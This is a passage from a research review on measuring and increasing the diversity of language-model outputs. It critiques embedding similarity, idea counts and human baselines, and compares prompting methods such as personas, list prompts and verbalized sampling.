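which gives $q$ = 0.51. Using 32% instead of 20% gives 0.43. If some of the same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, as they surely do, $q$ has to be higher. Two random answers can't share an idea more often than the modal share, so the most common idea would make up at least 40% to 50% of the answers to a typical prompt. The two sets of figures come from different selections of prompts and models and possibly different sampling settings, so this is only a ballpark estimate. It suggests that the effect which survives the reanalysis is still substantial.

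Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well similarity separates the two kinds of pair. Their statistic is the AUC, or "area under the curve". Take one random pair of answers that share an idea and one random pair that don't. The AUC is the probability that the first pair has the higher similarity:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{same}}>s_{\text{different}})$$

A measure that ranked pairs at random would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. With the AI labels, the median over 15 prompts was 0.727, so similarity ranks the pairs in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. Using the clusters instead gave 0.777, but that figure has the circularity problem.

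Averaging over many pairs removes some of this noise but doesn't guarantee that the topics end up in the right order. Across the 12 metaphor topics, the rankings by embeddings and by AI labels had correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. By embeddings, for example, the answers about hope were more similar to each other than those about travel, which makes hope the less varied topic. By the labels, hope was more varied, with an effective number of 4.4 ideas compared with 3.0 for travel.

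Jiang and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They list as limitations that text embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation and that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple.

### What would people have written?

Even if half of all pairs do share an idea, that would not show that the models are unusually repetitive, because people might be just as predictable. Anyone asked to complete "as busy as a" will probably say "bee". The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model that nearly always chooses it could have collapsed onto one answer or could be faithfully reproducing what people write.

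Some agreement is also desirable. Emily Wenger, a professor at Duke University, said in AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* that we should expect models to be alike in many respects, such as using language properly and sticking to facts. She said we want originality that people find helpful.

As with the jokes, only human answers to the same prompts could settle this, and the natural comparison is the modal share. If 85% of models and 80% of people chose the river, the models would hardly reduce variety. If only 20% of people did, replacing human writers with chat models would remove a lot of it. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of the models' answers, but no human answers to the prompts.

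Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares models with humans on standardised creativity tests. According to the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), the models' answers were substantially more similar to one another than the human answers were, even after controlling for differences in response structure. The control matters because models often share a style, and two answers with the same layout can look alike even when their content differs.

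This is stronger evidence that models differ from people than anything in *Artificial Hivemind*, and it fits with the Reddit stories, where human writers were much further apart than models. But a creativity test tells people to be inventive, while someone who asks a chat model to "write a metaphor involving time" may be satisfied with a familiar one, such as a river. For requests like that, the gap between people and models could be larger or smaller. Even after controlling for structure, we don't know how well the similarity score tracks ideas, though errors in the score would create a gap only if they affected models and people differently.

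Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human baseline in a small pilot, paying people online to answer three prompts. They came to suspect that a language model had written most of the submissions, so they don't report the results as a baseline. Using those answers would have meant comparing models partly with models, which would make people look more repetitive than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest attention checks and some way of verifying who wrote each answer. Having people write in a supervised room would be slower but more convincing. Answers written before chat models existed would avoid the problem altogether, provided that someone had asked a suitable question.

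### Wording, judges and trained classifiers

Doubts about automatic measures of diversity predate ChatGPT. Tevet and Berant (2020) compared such measures with human judgment in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. According to *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), they turned any measure of similarity between two sentences into a diversity score for a set by averaging it over all pairs and taking the inverse. They measured variety of form with shared n-grams and variety of content with embeddings, and found a notable gap between the automatic scores and what people perceived.

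Schaeffer and colleagues report that cosine similarity between embeddings was the best automatic measure of content, but it was less accurate than human raters. It and the other measures based on neural networks did worse on a subset of texts that Tevet and Berant had built so that variety of form did not indicate variety of content. Sets with more ideas usually have more varied wording too, so a measure can seem to detect ideas when it is partly detecting wording. A diversity prompt that only produced fancier language could therefore raise the score.

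The human study in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that people judged how alike two responses were by both content and form, while embeddings of whole responses captured content only partially and form hardly at all. Someone who complains that a chatbot's answers are all the same may be reacting to layout or tone, which cosine similarity would mostly miss.

The two results seem to conflict, since embeddings depend on form in one and hardly reflect it in the other. Differences between the texts may explain some of this. Tevet and Berant used older embedding models and, it seems, mostly sets of sentences, whereas the later study used full chatbot responses. "Form" can also mean word choice in one study and headings, structure and conversational habits in the other. In both studies, embeddings only partly reflect content.

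Language models can judge similarity in place of embeddings, but they have their own biases. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges give higher ratings to text resembling their own output, and that ratings change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. Using one language model to decide whether others are too alike is therefore somewhat circular.

Jiang and colleagues give another reason for caution about automatic scores. They had 25 people rate the quality of each of 750 answers (15 answers to each of 50 prompts) and compared the average ratings with scores from AI judges and from reward models, which developers use in post-training to score answers. The automatic scores followed the human ratings less closely when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. The study tested quality rather than sameness, but the result matters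 here because a varied set of answers should contain equally good alternatives.

GPT-4 did much better than embeddings at matching human judgments of plot similarity in the *Echoes in AI* check, though that covered only 20 pairs. The type of question probably matters. A judge asked to rate the similarity of two answers from 1 to 10 has to choose its own standard, while a reader can check the text to confirm the answer to "What does this answer compare time to?" Schaeffer and colleagues defend their labels on these grounds. This defence works well for metaphors but would be weaker for stories, where there is no single phrase to point to.

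Another option is to train a classifier, a model that learns from human decisions about which answers count as the same. *NOVELTYBENCH* uses one that reached an AUC of 0.81 on human labels it hadn't been trained on. That's higher than the 0.727 for cosine similarity, but the two figures come from different prompts and labels, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even at 0.81, the classifier would rank about one in five comparisons wrongly, and it may do worse on kinds of request missing from its training data.

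Human judgment remains the standard for all of these methods, but Tevet and Berant found that people struggle to rate the diversity of a set once it has more than about ten sentences. Comparing two answers at a time is easier, but 50 answers make 1,225 pairs, and 1,250 answers to a single prompt make more than 780,000. It takes less work to have a model label everything and have people check a random sample without knowing which prompt or model produced each answer.

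Schaeffer and colleagues propose a larger version of Tevet and Berant's experiment. Researchers would collect human similarity judgments on matched sets of answers to real users' prompts, then check how closely embeddings, AI judges and word counts agree with those judgments. They could also use the judgments, rather than convention, to set a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no measure that has passed such a test at the scale of the hivemind claims.

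## What happens when the prompt asks for originality?

Jiang and colleagues concluded from their hivemind measurements that developers would have to change how they train models. They had tried one remedy that needs no training, min-p sampling, but they hadn't tried asking for originality. With min-p sampling, 61% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

Min-p discards every token that is much less probable than the most probable one. If a model has a 98% chance of joking about a scarecrow and a 2% chance of joking about a bicycle, a cutoff at a tenth of the top probability rules out the bicycle. Min-p only removes options. The hope is that removing the nonsense makes high temperatures usable, which then provide the variety.

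Human ratings give little support for the claim that min-p sampling improves quality or diversity. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed ratings collected by the inventors of min-p. The inventors had compared min-p with two other samplers but left one of them out of their analysis, along with a third of the scores. The reanalysis included 12 tests of whether people rated min-p above the other two for quality or diversity. Only one result, for quality, stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a second study by the inventors, min-p scored higher than its competition only at settings where its own scores were lower than at other settings.

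So a method with no demonstrated effect on variety failed to increase variety, which tells us little about other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues make this argument in their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, and add that Jiang and colleagues didn't show that any change to training would work either. (The critique and the reanalysis share a lead author, but the ratings came from min-p's inventors.)

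Changing the prompt makes the model compute new probabilities, while a sampler can only adjust the ones it has already computed. If the model gives the bicycle joke a 2% chance after "tell me a joke", it might give it a 30% chance after a request for an unusual joke, even with the same sampler.

### Six ways to ask for a metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the 12 topics and 15 models from their earlier analysis. They chose six phrasings in advance and collected 50 answers for each combination of topic, model and phrasing, or 54,000 in all. For the topic of time, the phrasings were:

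- the plain request, "Write a metaphor about time"
- "Write a creative metaphor about time"
- "Write an original, memorable metaphor about time that avoids clichés"
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with bonus points for creativity and originality
- the plain request after "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés"
- the plain request, plus an instruction to consider what most language models would write and deliberately do something else

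One of their main measures was effective rank, which describes how many directions a set of embeddings spreads out in. It starts from the covariance matrix of the vectors, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares $p_i$, and

$$\text{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

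Effective rank uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas, but with directions of variation in place of ideas. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions.

All five rewordings raised the effective rank of the answers. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average for the 750 pooled answers per topic from 43.7 to 120.2. For the 50 answers from a single model, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9. A second embedding model gave similar results. Longer answers can't explain the increase, since the poet prompt typically made answers about 26% shorter.

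But answers can vary in 120 directions without containing 120 ideas. Under the plain prompt, four in five metaphors about time used a river, and each model's answers about time were more similar on average than its answers on any other topic. Yet time had the second-highest effective rank of the 12 topics within a model. Effective rank depends only on how evenly the answers' differences are divided among directions, not on how far apart the answers are. Many small variations on the river metaphor can therefore produce a high effective rank, and so could a poet prompt that only made the metaphor more elaborate.

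Average similarity does depend on distance, and it changed less. The poet prompt lowered it from about 0.66 to 0.56 in the pooled answers (converted from the published figures). Schaeffer and colleagues compared the direction of each model's average embedding, and the poet prompt increased the differences between models on only one of the 12 topics. Each model's answers became more varied, but different models stayed in much the same region of the embedding space.

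### Did the ideas change?

To test whether the gains were only in wording, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the ideas in answers to two of the reworded prompts, as it had for the plain prompt. They used two samples of 100 answers per topic. An idea again counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it, and they treated answers that expressed no such idea as unclassifiable.

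| Average over 12 topics | Plain | Poet | Avoid what most models would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Ideas with at least ten answers | 3.62 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Unclassifiable answers | 0.20 | 0.39–0.45 | 0.39–0.45 |

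The most common idea clearly became less common under the poet prompt. Its share of all answers fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of topic and sample and stayed the same in the other. Some of that fall comes from the extra answers that Claude couldn't classify, but the share also fell, by less, among the answers that Claude could classify. Nearly half of the poet prompt's unclassifiable answers would have to be unrecognized versions of the most common idea to explain away the fall in its share of all answers.

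The effective number of ideas barely changed, and no change in any of the idea counts was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.39). The prompts may still have added ideas, because the method could hardly have detected many new ones. An idea had to appear in at least ten answers to be counted. With only 55 to 61 classifiable answers, the count typically couldn't exceed five or six, and it would be zero if every answer gave a different idea.

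A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $u$ be the fraction of unclassifiable answers, and suppose they contain $m$ equally common ideas that aren't among the counted ones. If the counted ideas have an effective number of $N_{\text{kept}}$, the total is

$$N=\exp\big(-u\ln u-(1-u)\ln(1-u)+(1-u)\ln N_{\text{kept}}+u\ln m\big)$$

If every unclassifiable answer were a separate idea, the effective number of ideas would rise from about 8 under the plain prompt to between 19 and 24 under the other two. If those answers were all unclear versions of the counted ideas, in the same proportions, it would rise only from 3.3 to 4.0. The data therefore fit anything from almost no new ideas to more than twice as many ideas. These estimates are rough because they use averages across topics, but reading the unclassifiable answers could narrow the range.

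The small number of topics is another limitation. The test compares how many topics rose in count with how many fell, and with 12 topics, at least ten have to change in the same direction for a significant result. A prompt that added ideas in nine topics and removed them in three would not reach significance.

The labels also combine all 15 models, with only six or seven answers from each. If each model had one favourite metaphor and the poet prompt gave each a different favourite, the most common idea would make up a smaller share of the combined answers, but someone using a single model would see as much repetition as before. The rise in effective rank within each model makes this extreme case unlikely, but that measure has the problem with rivers. The most common idea could also differ between prompts. An instruction to avoid what most models would write might partly replace the most obvious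 metaphor with the second most obvious.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the new answers were any good. A metaphor too odd for Claude to classify might be a real discovery or might not make sense.

### Eight people name a horse

Zhang and colleagues tested a more general request for novelty in *NOVELTYBENCH* and counted different answers instead of directions. To count them, they trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers that they had labelled by hand, then tested it on another 100. Its accuracy is 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. At either accuracy, its counts are unreliable for a single prompt, though more useful as averages over many.

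The prompt experiment used 100 requests with many valid answers, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die, telling a riddle or recommending a car. Eight people also answered each request, giving a human baseline for the same prompts, which most studies lack. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o gave three versions of "Silver Mist" in five answers, along with "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". The people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, while the eight people named eight different cars.

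All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues expected them to be less varied than people in general. But they were the researchers themselves and knew the study was about variety, which could have made their answers more varied than those of people with no stake in the result.

Zhang and colleagues then compared four ways of getting eight answers from each of three models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

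- **Resampling:** they sent the same prompt in separate conversations.
- **Paraphrasing:** they worded the request differently each time.
- **System prompt:** they added a standing instruction that described the model as "a producer of unique answers" and told it to give each user a novel one.
- **In-context regeneration:** they asked for a different answer in the same conversation, with all the earlier answers still in view.

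Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only marginally. Regeneration brought all three models roughly level with the human writers.

They also calculated a score that combined variety with quality. A repeated answer earned nothing, and each successive answer counted 0.8 times as much as the one before, because a user might stop asking. With regeneration, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro beat the human writers on this score. But a reward model trained to score chatbot replies judged the quality, and it may have underrated answers like "Greg".

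The system prompt is weak because it calls for an answer unlike those given to other users, which the model can't see. If the model replaced "Silver Mist" with "Moonshadow" in every conversation, all eight answers would still be the same name. With regeneration, the model can see "Silver Mist" and avoid it, but a second user might receive the same eight answers, as with a list of jokes.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the system prompt's weak effect agrees with their own idea count. It fits less well with the fall in the most common idea's share. If a model gives its most common answer much less often, eight of its answers should usually include more distinct ones. The difference might come from pooling the models, or from the tasks, since a request for novelty can increase variety more in metaphors than in answers to "Name one person who won the Fields Medal". The three models were also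 older than most of those in the metaphor experiment and may have followed such instructions less well.

### Giving the model somewhere to go

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) tried a more specific instruction on newer models. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for eight-sentence stories, unusual uses for everyday objects, and advertising slogans. Across 12 tasks, they collected 150 answers for each combination of task, model and method.

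Even their baseline prompt asked for a novel response, which is as far as many other comparisons go. The stronger version also told the model to "stand out from other responses that might be generated" for the task. Like the *NOVELTYBENCH* system prompt, it didn't include those responses, so the model had to predict them.

The second approach starts with a single planning call, in which the model divides the valid answers into five broad directions. The planning prompt rules out directions that differ only in tone or wording, and directions that name a particular answer. For uses of an old shoe, the five might include gardening, art and animal care. The software then requests 30 answers in each direction, using a separate conversation for each answer.

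Ibrahim and colleagues also showed the model one or more earlier answers and asked for a new one. The table gives the increase in average embedding distance (one minus the cosine similarity) over the baseline. Every row includes the "stand out" instruction.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Five directions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
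| Best result from showing other conversations' answers | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The instruction had a small but consistent effect and used only about 10% more tokens. The map had a much larger effect. For GPT-5.4, the map used 1.6 times as many tokens as the baseline. The best method that showed earlier answers used 3.7 times as many, and it has to generate those answers first.

The map should also limit how common any one idea can be. If the five directions don't overlap, no idea can appear in more than 20% of the answers, even if all 30 answers in each direction are identical. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't count ideas, but they grouped the answers to each task into 12 or 15 regions and measured how evenly the answers were spread among them. Matching the spread of all 150 baseline answers took an average of 7.4 answers with the map and the instruction, compared with 17.9 with the instruction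 alone. The regions came from embeddings, so they may partly reflect wording.

Asking a model to be different may not be enough. In one of the weaker methods, Ibrahim and colleagues picked three earlier answers that were far apart and included the same three in every conversation. This improved the spread across regions, but the improvement was smaller when the prompt also told the model to stand out from the three. Perhaps a model told to avoid the same examples in every conversation tends to find the same alternatives. The map avoids this by directing different conversations to different places.

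Similarly, in *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), a test of a tool for human–AI creative work, prompts based on associative thinking produced significantly more diverse ideas than prompts that simply asked for creative and diverse ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that the "stand out" instruction also raised quality, by between 0.25 and 0.38 standard deviations. But automatic scorers judged the stories and unusual uses for creativity, which is close to what the instruction asked for. The slogans earned points for not reusing phrases from other slogans, which is nearly a measure of variety. The main result held when GPT-5.4 judged the slogans instead, and when the researchers left the slogans out. It is still unknown whether people would prefer the more varied answers.

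### One poet or many ordinary people

The poet prompt gives every conversation the same persona. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that each conversation should get a different one, and that the personas needn't be creative. They asked GPT-4o and human participants for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted the ideas into categories instead of using embeddings, which had rated a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope as much more alike than two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat fruit.

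Researchers predicted that ordinary personas, such as a "Zumba-loving college student", would produce more variety than famous innovators such as Steve Jobs and Elon Musk. Texts often mention the innovators together, so prompts that name them may lead the model to similar ideas.

In the experiments, ordinary personas made separate conversations differ more from each other, but they also made the ten ideas within each conversation more repetitive, perhaps because the persona stays in the prompt and keeps steering the ideas towards the same interests. Deng and colleagues countered this repetition by having the model draft short titles, revise them to be more different, and then write out the ideas. With both techniques, the model's ideas were more diverse than the human participants'.

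Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, also found that randomly assigned personas made ideas for products aimed at college students more diverse, as measured by semantic distance. Varied design constraints did too, which suggests that personas are just one way to make prompts differ.

Some of this variety comes from the prompt rather than the model. A prompt that mentions Zumba makes a dance product more likely, much as "a bicycle with tired wheels" supplies most of a joke. This doesn't matter to a company that wants a long list of ideas, but it makes the variety weaker evidence of what the model would produce if asked only to be original.

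### Which instructions change the idea?

Among the direct requests for originality, only the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid what most models would write have been shown to make the dominant idea less common, and only for metaphors from a pool of models. For "creative", "avoids clichés", "unexpected domain", "stand out" and the five directions, there are only embedding results. Directions that differ in content are still more likely to change the ideas than a single adjective is.

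No study here shows that an instruction changes only the wording. The closest evidence comes from *NOVELTYBENCH*, where a system prompt barely increased the number of distinct answers, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report how much the wording changed. To show that only the wording changed, researchers would need to measure wording and ideas in the same answers and find that the wording became more varied while a complete count of ideas, including rare ones, stayed the same.

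Even instructions that have nothing to do with originality can change scores on the usual measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares ten prompts for a task about unusual uses of objects. The prompt that banned titles and colons stood out for its low semantic diversity. The ban might have discouraged some ideas or just made the answers look more alike.

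## Does asking for several answers at once bring out more ideas?

*NOVELTYBENCH* tested four methods, and the one that brought models level with people kept earlier answers in the model's context. Asking for a list does this within a single reply. Suppose a model gives the scarecrow joke 80% of the time, and a bicycle joke and a skeleton joke 10% each. After the scarecrow joke appears in a list of different jokes, the other two each have a 50% chance of coming next.

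But nothing stops the model from repeating itself across replies. Say two people each ask for five jokes, and the first gets jokes about a scarecrow, atoms, a bicycle, a skeleton and a tomato. Here are two lists that the second person might get:

- **The same five jokes, reworded and in a different order.** The ten texts contain five jokes, with an effective number of 5.
- **The scarecrow, the atoms and three new jokes.** The ten texts contain eight jokes, with an effective number of about 7.6.

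The most common joke makes up 20% of the texts in both cases, so the modal share doesn't distinguish them. Looking at one list at a time doesn't either, since every list has five different jokes. Ten separate replies that follow the 80/10/10 split have an effective number of 1.9, so lists look like a big improvement by this measure even when the second person receives nothing new. If both lists open with the scarecrow joke, two people who each use only the first joke are no better off than before.

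Asking a model for more lists brings new answers, but around half of what the new lists contain has already appeared. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and asked models to list all the answers they could think of, repeating each request until they had 50 answers. They then counted the distinct answers with the classifier from *NOVELTYBENCH*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about seven answers per list, so it took about seven lists to reach 50. There would have been 50 distinct answers if the lists had never overlapped, and about seven if they had all been the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24 distinct answers, and GPT-5.4 gave 27.

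Liu and colleagues also compared lists with requests for one or two answers. These are the averages when they picked one of 18 openly available models at random for each request:

| Answers requested per reply | Distinct answers among 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All the model can think of | 27.8 | 3.7 |

The list prompt doubled the number of distinct answers. This is stronger evidence than most of the results for originality prompts, because the classifier is meant to identify whether two answers are different, rather than measure how far apart their embeddings are. The classifier makes mistakes, but they would have to be very different on lists to produce a gap this large.

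A reward model scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. Scores fell as the number of answers rose, and answers later in a list scored lower than earlier ones. Some of this may be because the answers were shorter, since a one-line summary of a story, for example, is less useful than the story itself. On another set of prompts, answers in lists were about two-thirds shorter than single answers.

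### Adding probabilities to the list

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate list prompt. (This Zhang is not the lead author of *NOVELTYBENCH*.) It asks for five responses, each with its text and a numerical probability. It also tells the model to sample them at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as part of its reply, and they may not match the ones the software uses to draw tokens.

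Zhang and colleagues base the method on an explanation of why chat models repeat themselves. In one common form of post-training, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text as more truthful if it is easy to read.

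Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Familiar text has a high probability, so the reward, leaving out noise, is

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for familiarity. Training also includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The distribution that best balances the reward against the penalty is

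$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The power $\gamma$ is $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is above 1 whenever people prefer familiar text. If several answers are equally good, the exponential is the same for all of them, so only $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\gamma$ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

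Raising each answer's probability to a power above 1 works like a low temperature applied to whole answers instead of tokens. It can make an answer very rare but not impossible, because a positive probability raised to any power stays positive. The third joke is four times rarer than before, but someone who asked for a joke 50 times would still probably hear it. If post-training did only this, it would suppress ideas without removing any.

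To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer dataset, in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, people tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. In four other sets of preferences, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. However, this test didn't hold correctness equal, and GPT-4 had made the choices in one of the sets.

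Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may assign clearer text a higher probability. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text could therefore be a preference for better writing.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of $\alpha$ use the average per token. For a 100-token answer, an estimate of 0.57 would become 0.0057 in the formula. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, $\gamma$ would then be 1.06 instead of 6.7, and raising the probabilities of the three jokes to that power would hardly change them. So the data are better evidence that a bias exists than that it is strong enough to explain mode collapse.

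### Why would probabilities help?

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a fully collapsed model, which always gives the same reply to a given prompt, can produce varied answers if the prompt asks for several at once. If the prompt asks for one joke, the reply is the base model's most probable joke. If it asks for five, the reply is a fixed list, and picking from it at random gives each joke 20% of the time. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the reply can assign 50% to one joke and 5% to another. Picking jokes at those rates could then reproduce the base model's distribution.

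This proof shows only that such a reply is possible. For a model to give one, its stated probabilities have to be right. Zhang and colleagues report one encouraging case, in which Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities for the names of US states were close to how often the names appear in a large collection of web text.

The *Verbalized Sampling* abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a less formal explanation, which is that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to produce a single "typical" answer. This would apply almost as well to asking for an ordinary list.

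### What improved, and by which measure?

Zhang and colleagues compared their prompt with separate requests for one answer each ("direct prompting"), requests for an ordinary list, and several other methods. They kept the total number of answers the same for each method and tested models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task | Measure | Result with verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
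| Poems, stories and jokes | Embedding distance | 1.6 to 2.1 times direct prompting |
| Poems, stories and jokes | Human ratings of pairs | More varied than direct prompting or lists |
| Questions with at least 20 correct answers | Share of correct answers found in 100 attempts | Higher than direct prompting or lists |
| Simulated conversations about a donation | Donation amounts, word variety and embedding distance | Closer to real people than direct prompting |
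| Invented maths problems | Test accuracy of models trained on the problems | 36.1%, against 34.3% for lists and 30.6% for direct prompting |

Only the third row counts distinct answers. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions such as "Name a US state" and requested 20 answers per reply. Nearly all the answers were correct with every method, so wrong answers don't explain the extra variety. But the questions have known answers, and recalling the less obvious ones is a different task from inventing an unusual plot.

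In the donation task, one model played a potential donor while another tried to persuade it to give money to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling matched the real donations about as well as a small model trained on real conversations. This is useful evidence about realism, but weak evidence about how many ideas the model can produce. The maths result is also indirect, because although more varied problems may have made better training material, Zhang and colleagues inferred this from test scores.

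The headline gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times is for creative writing and was measured with embeddings. Each kind of text had 100 prompts, with 30 answers per prompt, which the list methods produced five at a time. A fall in average similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 would double the score, even if the number of ideas had not doubled.

The score also gives all 30 answers equal weight, so it ignores the probabilities the model wrote down. The proof's advantage over ordinary lists depends on picking answers at the stated probabilities, so it can't explain the gains in creative writing. If the longer prompt does better there, it must be because asking for probabilities, or for random samples, changes which answers the model writes.

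The printed examples do contain new ideas. Asked directly for a joke about drinking, a model told five versions of the joke about atoms, now set in a bar. With verbalized sampling, it told five unrelated jokes, including one about a ghost who orders vodka. For stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three direct attempts all open with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. The stories from verbalized sampling are about a friend who emigrates and announces it by email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses during a set. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how common the effect is.

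The human ratings are more systematic. Thirty people per task rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They were told to judge similarity by plot, style, or set-up and punchline, depending on the task.

| | Direct prompting | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 25.7% improvement in human scores, but that figure matches only the poems. By the same calculation, the increase is about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes. For jokes, an ordinary list produced 1.10 of the 1.18 points gained. For stories, the list made almost no difference, and the longer verbalized sampling prompt added 0.30 points. This may be because a model writing a list can avoid repeating something as short as a punchline, while two stories can share a plot without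 sharing much text. The story ratings are probably the best evidence that verbalized sampling does more than an ordinary list, although the raters judged similarity and did not count distinct plots.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the judge, gave both kinds of list lower quality scores, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Two extended versions of the prompt raised both variety and quality in the larger models. In one, the model reasons before answering, and in the other, it produces further batches in the same conversation.

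### How much of the base model's variety comes back?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The figure comes from poems by Tülu 3, an open model family with 70 billion parameters in the version they used, whose developers released copies from each stage of post-training. The measure is again embedding distance:

| Stage | Direct prompting | Verbalized sampling |
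|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | – |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% | About 30% |
| After training on preferences | 10.8% | About 30% |

The last row gives 66.8% for verbalized sampling and 23.8% for direct prompting. But two sets of poems can be equally spread out without sharing any themes. To show that the base model's ideas had come back, researchers would have to identify those ideas and look for them in the chat model's answers. Some of the base model's variety might also come from off-topic poems, which would not be worth recovering.

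The comparison also gives the chat model an advantage, because it wrote each batch of five poems in a single reply and could avoid repeating itself, while the base model wrote its poems separately.

The table also raises a problem for the theory. With direct prompting, the score fell by 34.6 points, and 24.6 points of that drop came before the preference stage. A bias in people's preferences can't have caused that earlier drop unless the example answers reflected the same taste for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues accept that there are other causes, including training on examples and the fixed format of chat conversations. In this model, those causes seem to matter more.

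### Lists with and without probabilities

Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that verbalized sampling performed about as well as their ordinary list prompt or slightly worse, so they left it out of their main experiments. They tested it by adding a request for probabilities to two prompts that ask for all possible answers, one in the user's message and one in a system prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's coverage on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, and on open-ended requests. For open-ended requests, they define coverage as the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total.

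| Prompt | Fixed, 50 answers | Fixed, 1,000 answers | Open-ended, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, list only | 89.80% | 94.10% | 24.78% |
| User's message, with probabilities | 84.26% | 92.21% | 19.61% |
| System prompt, list only | 68.12% | 91.21% | 16.94% |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 68.59% | 92.00% | 17.50% |

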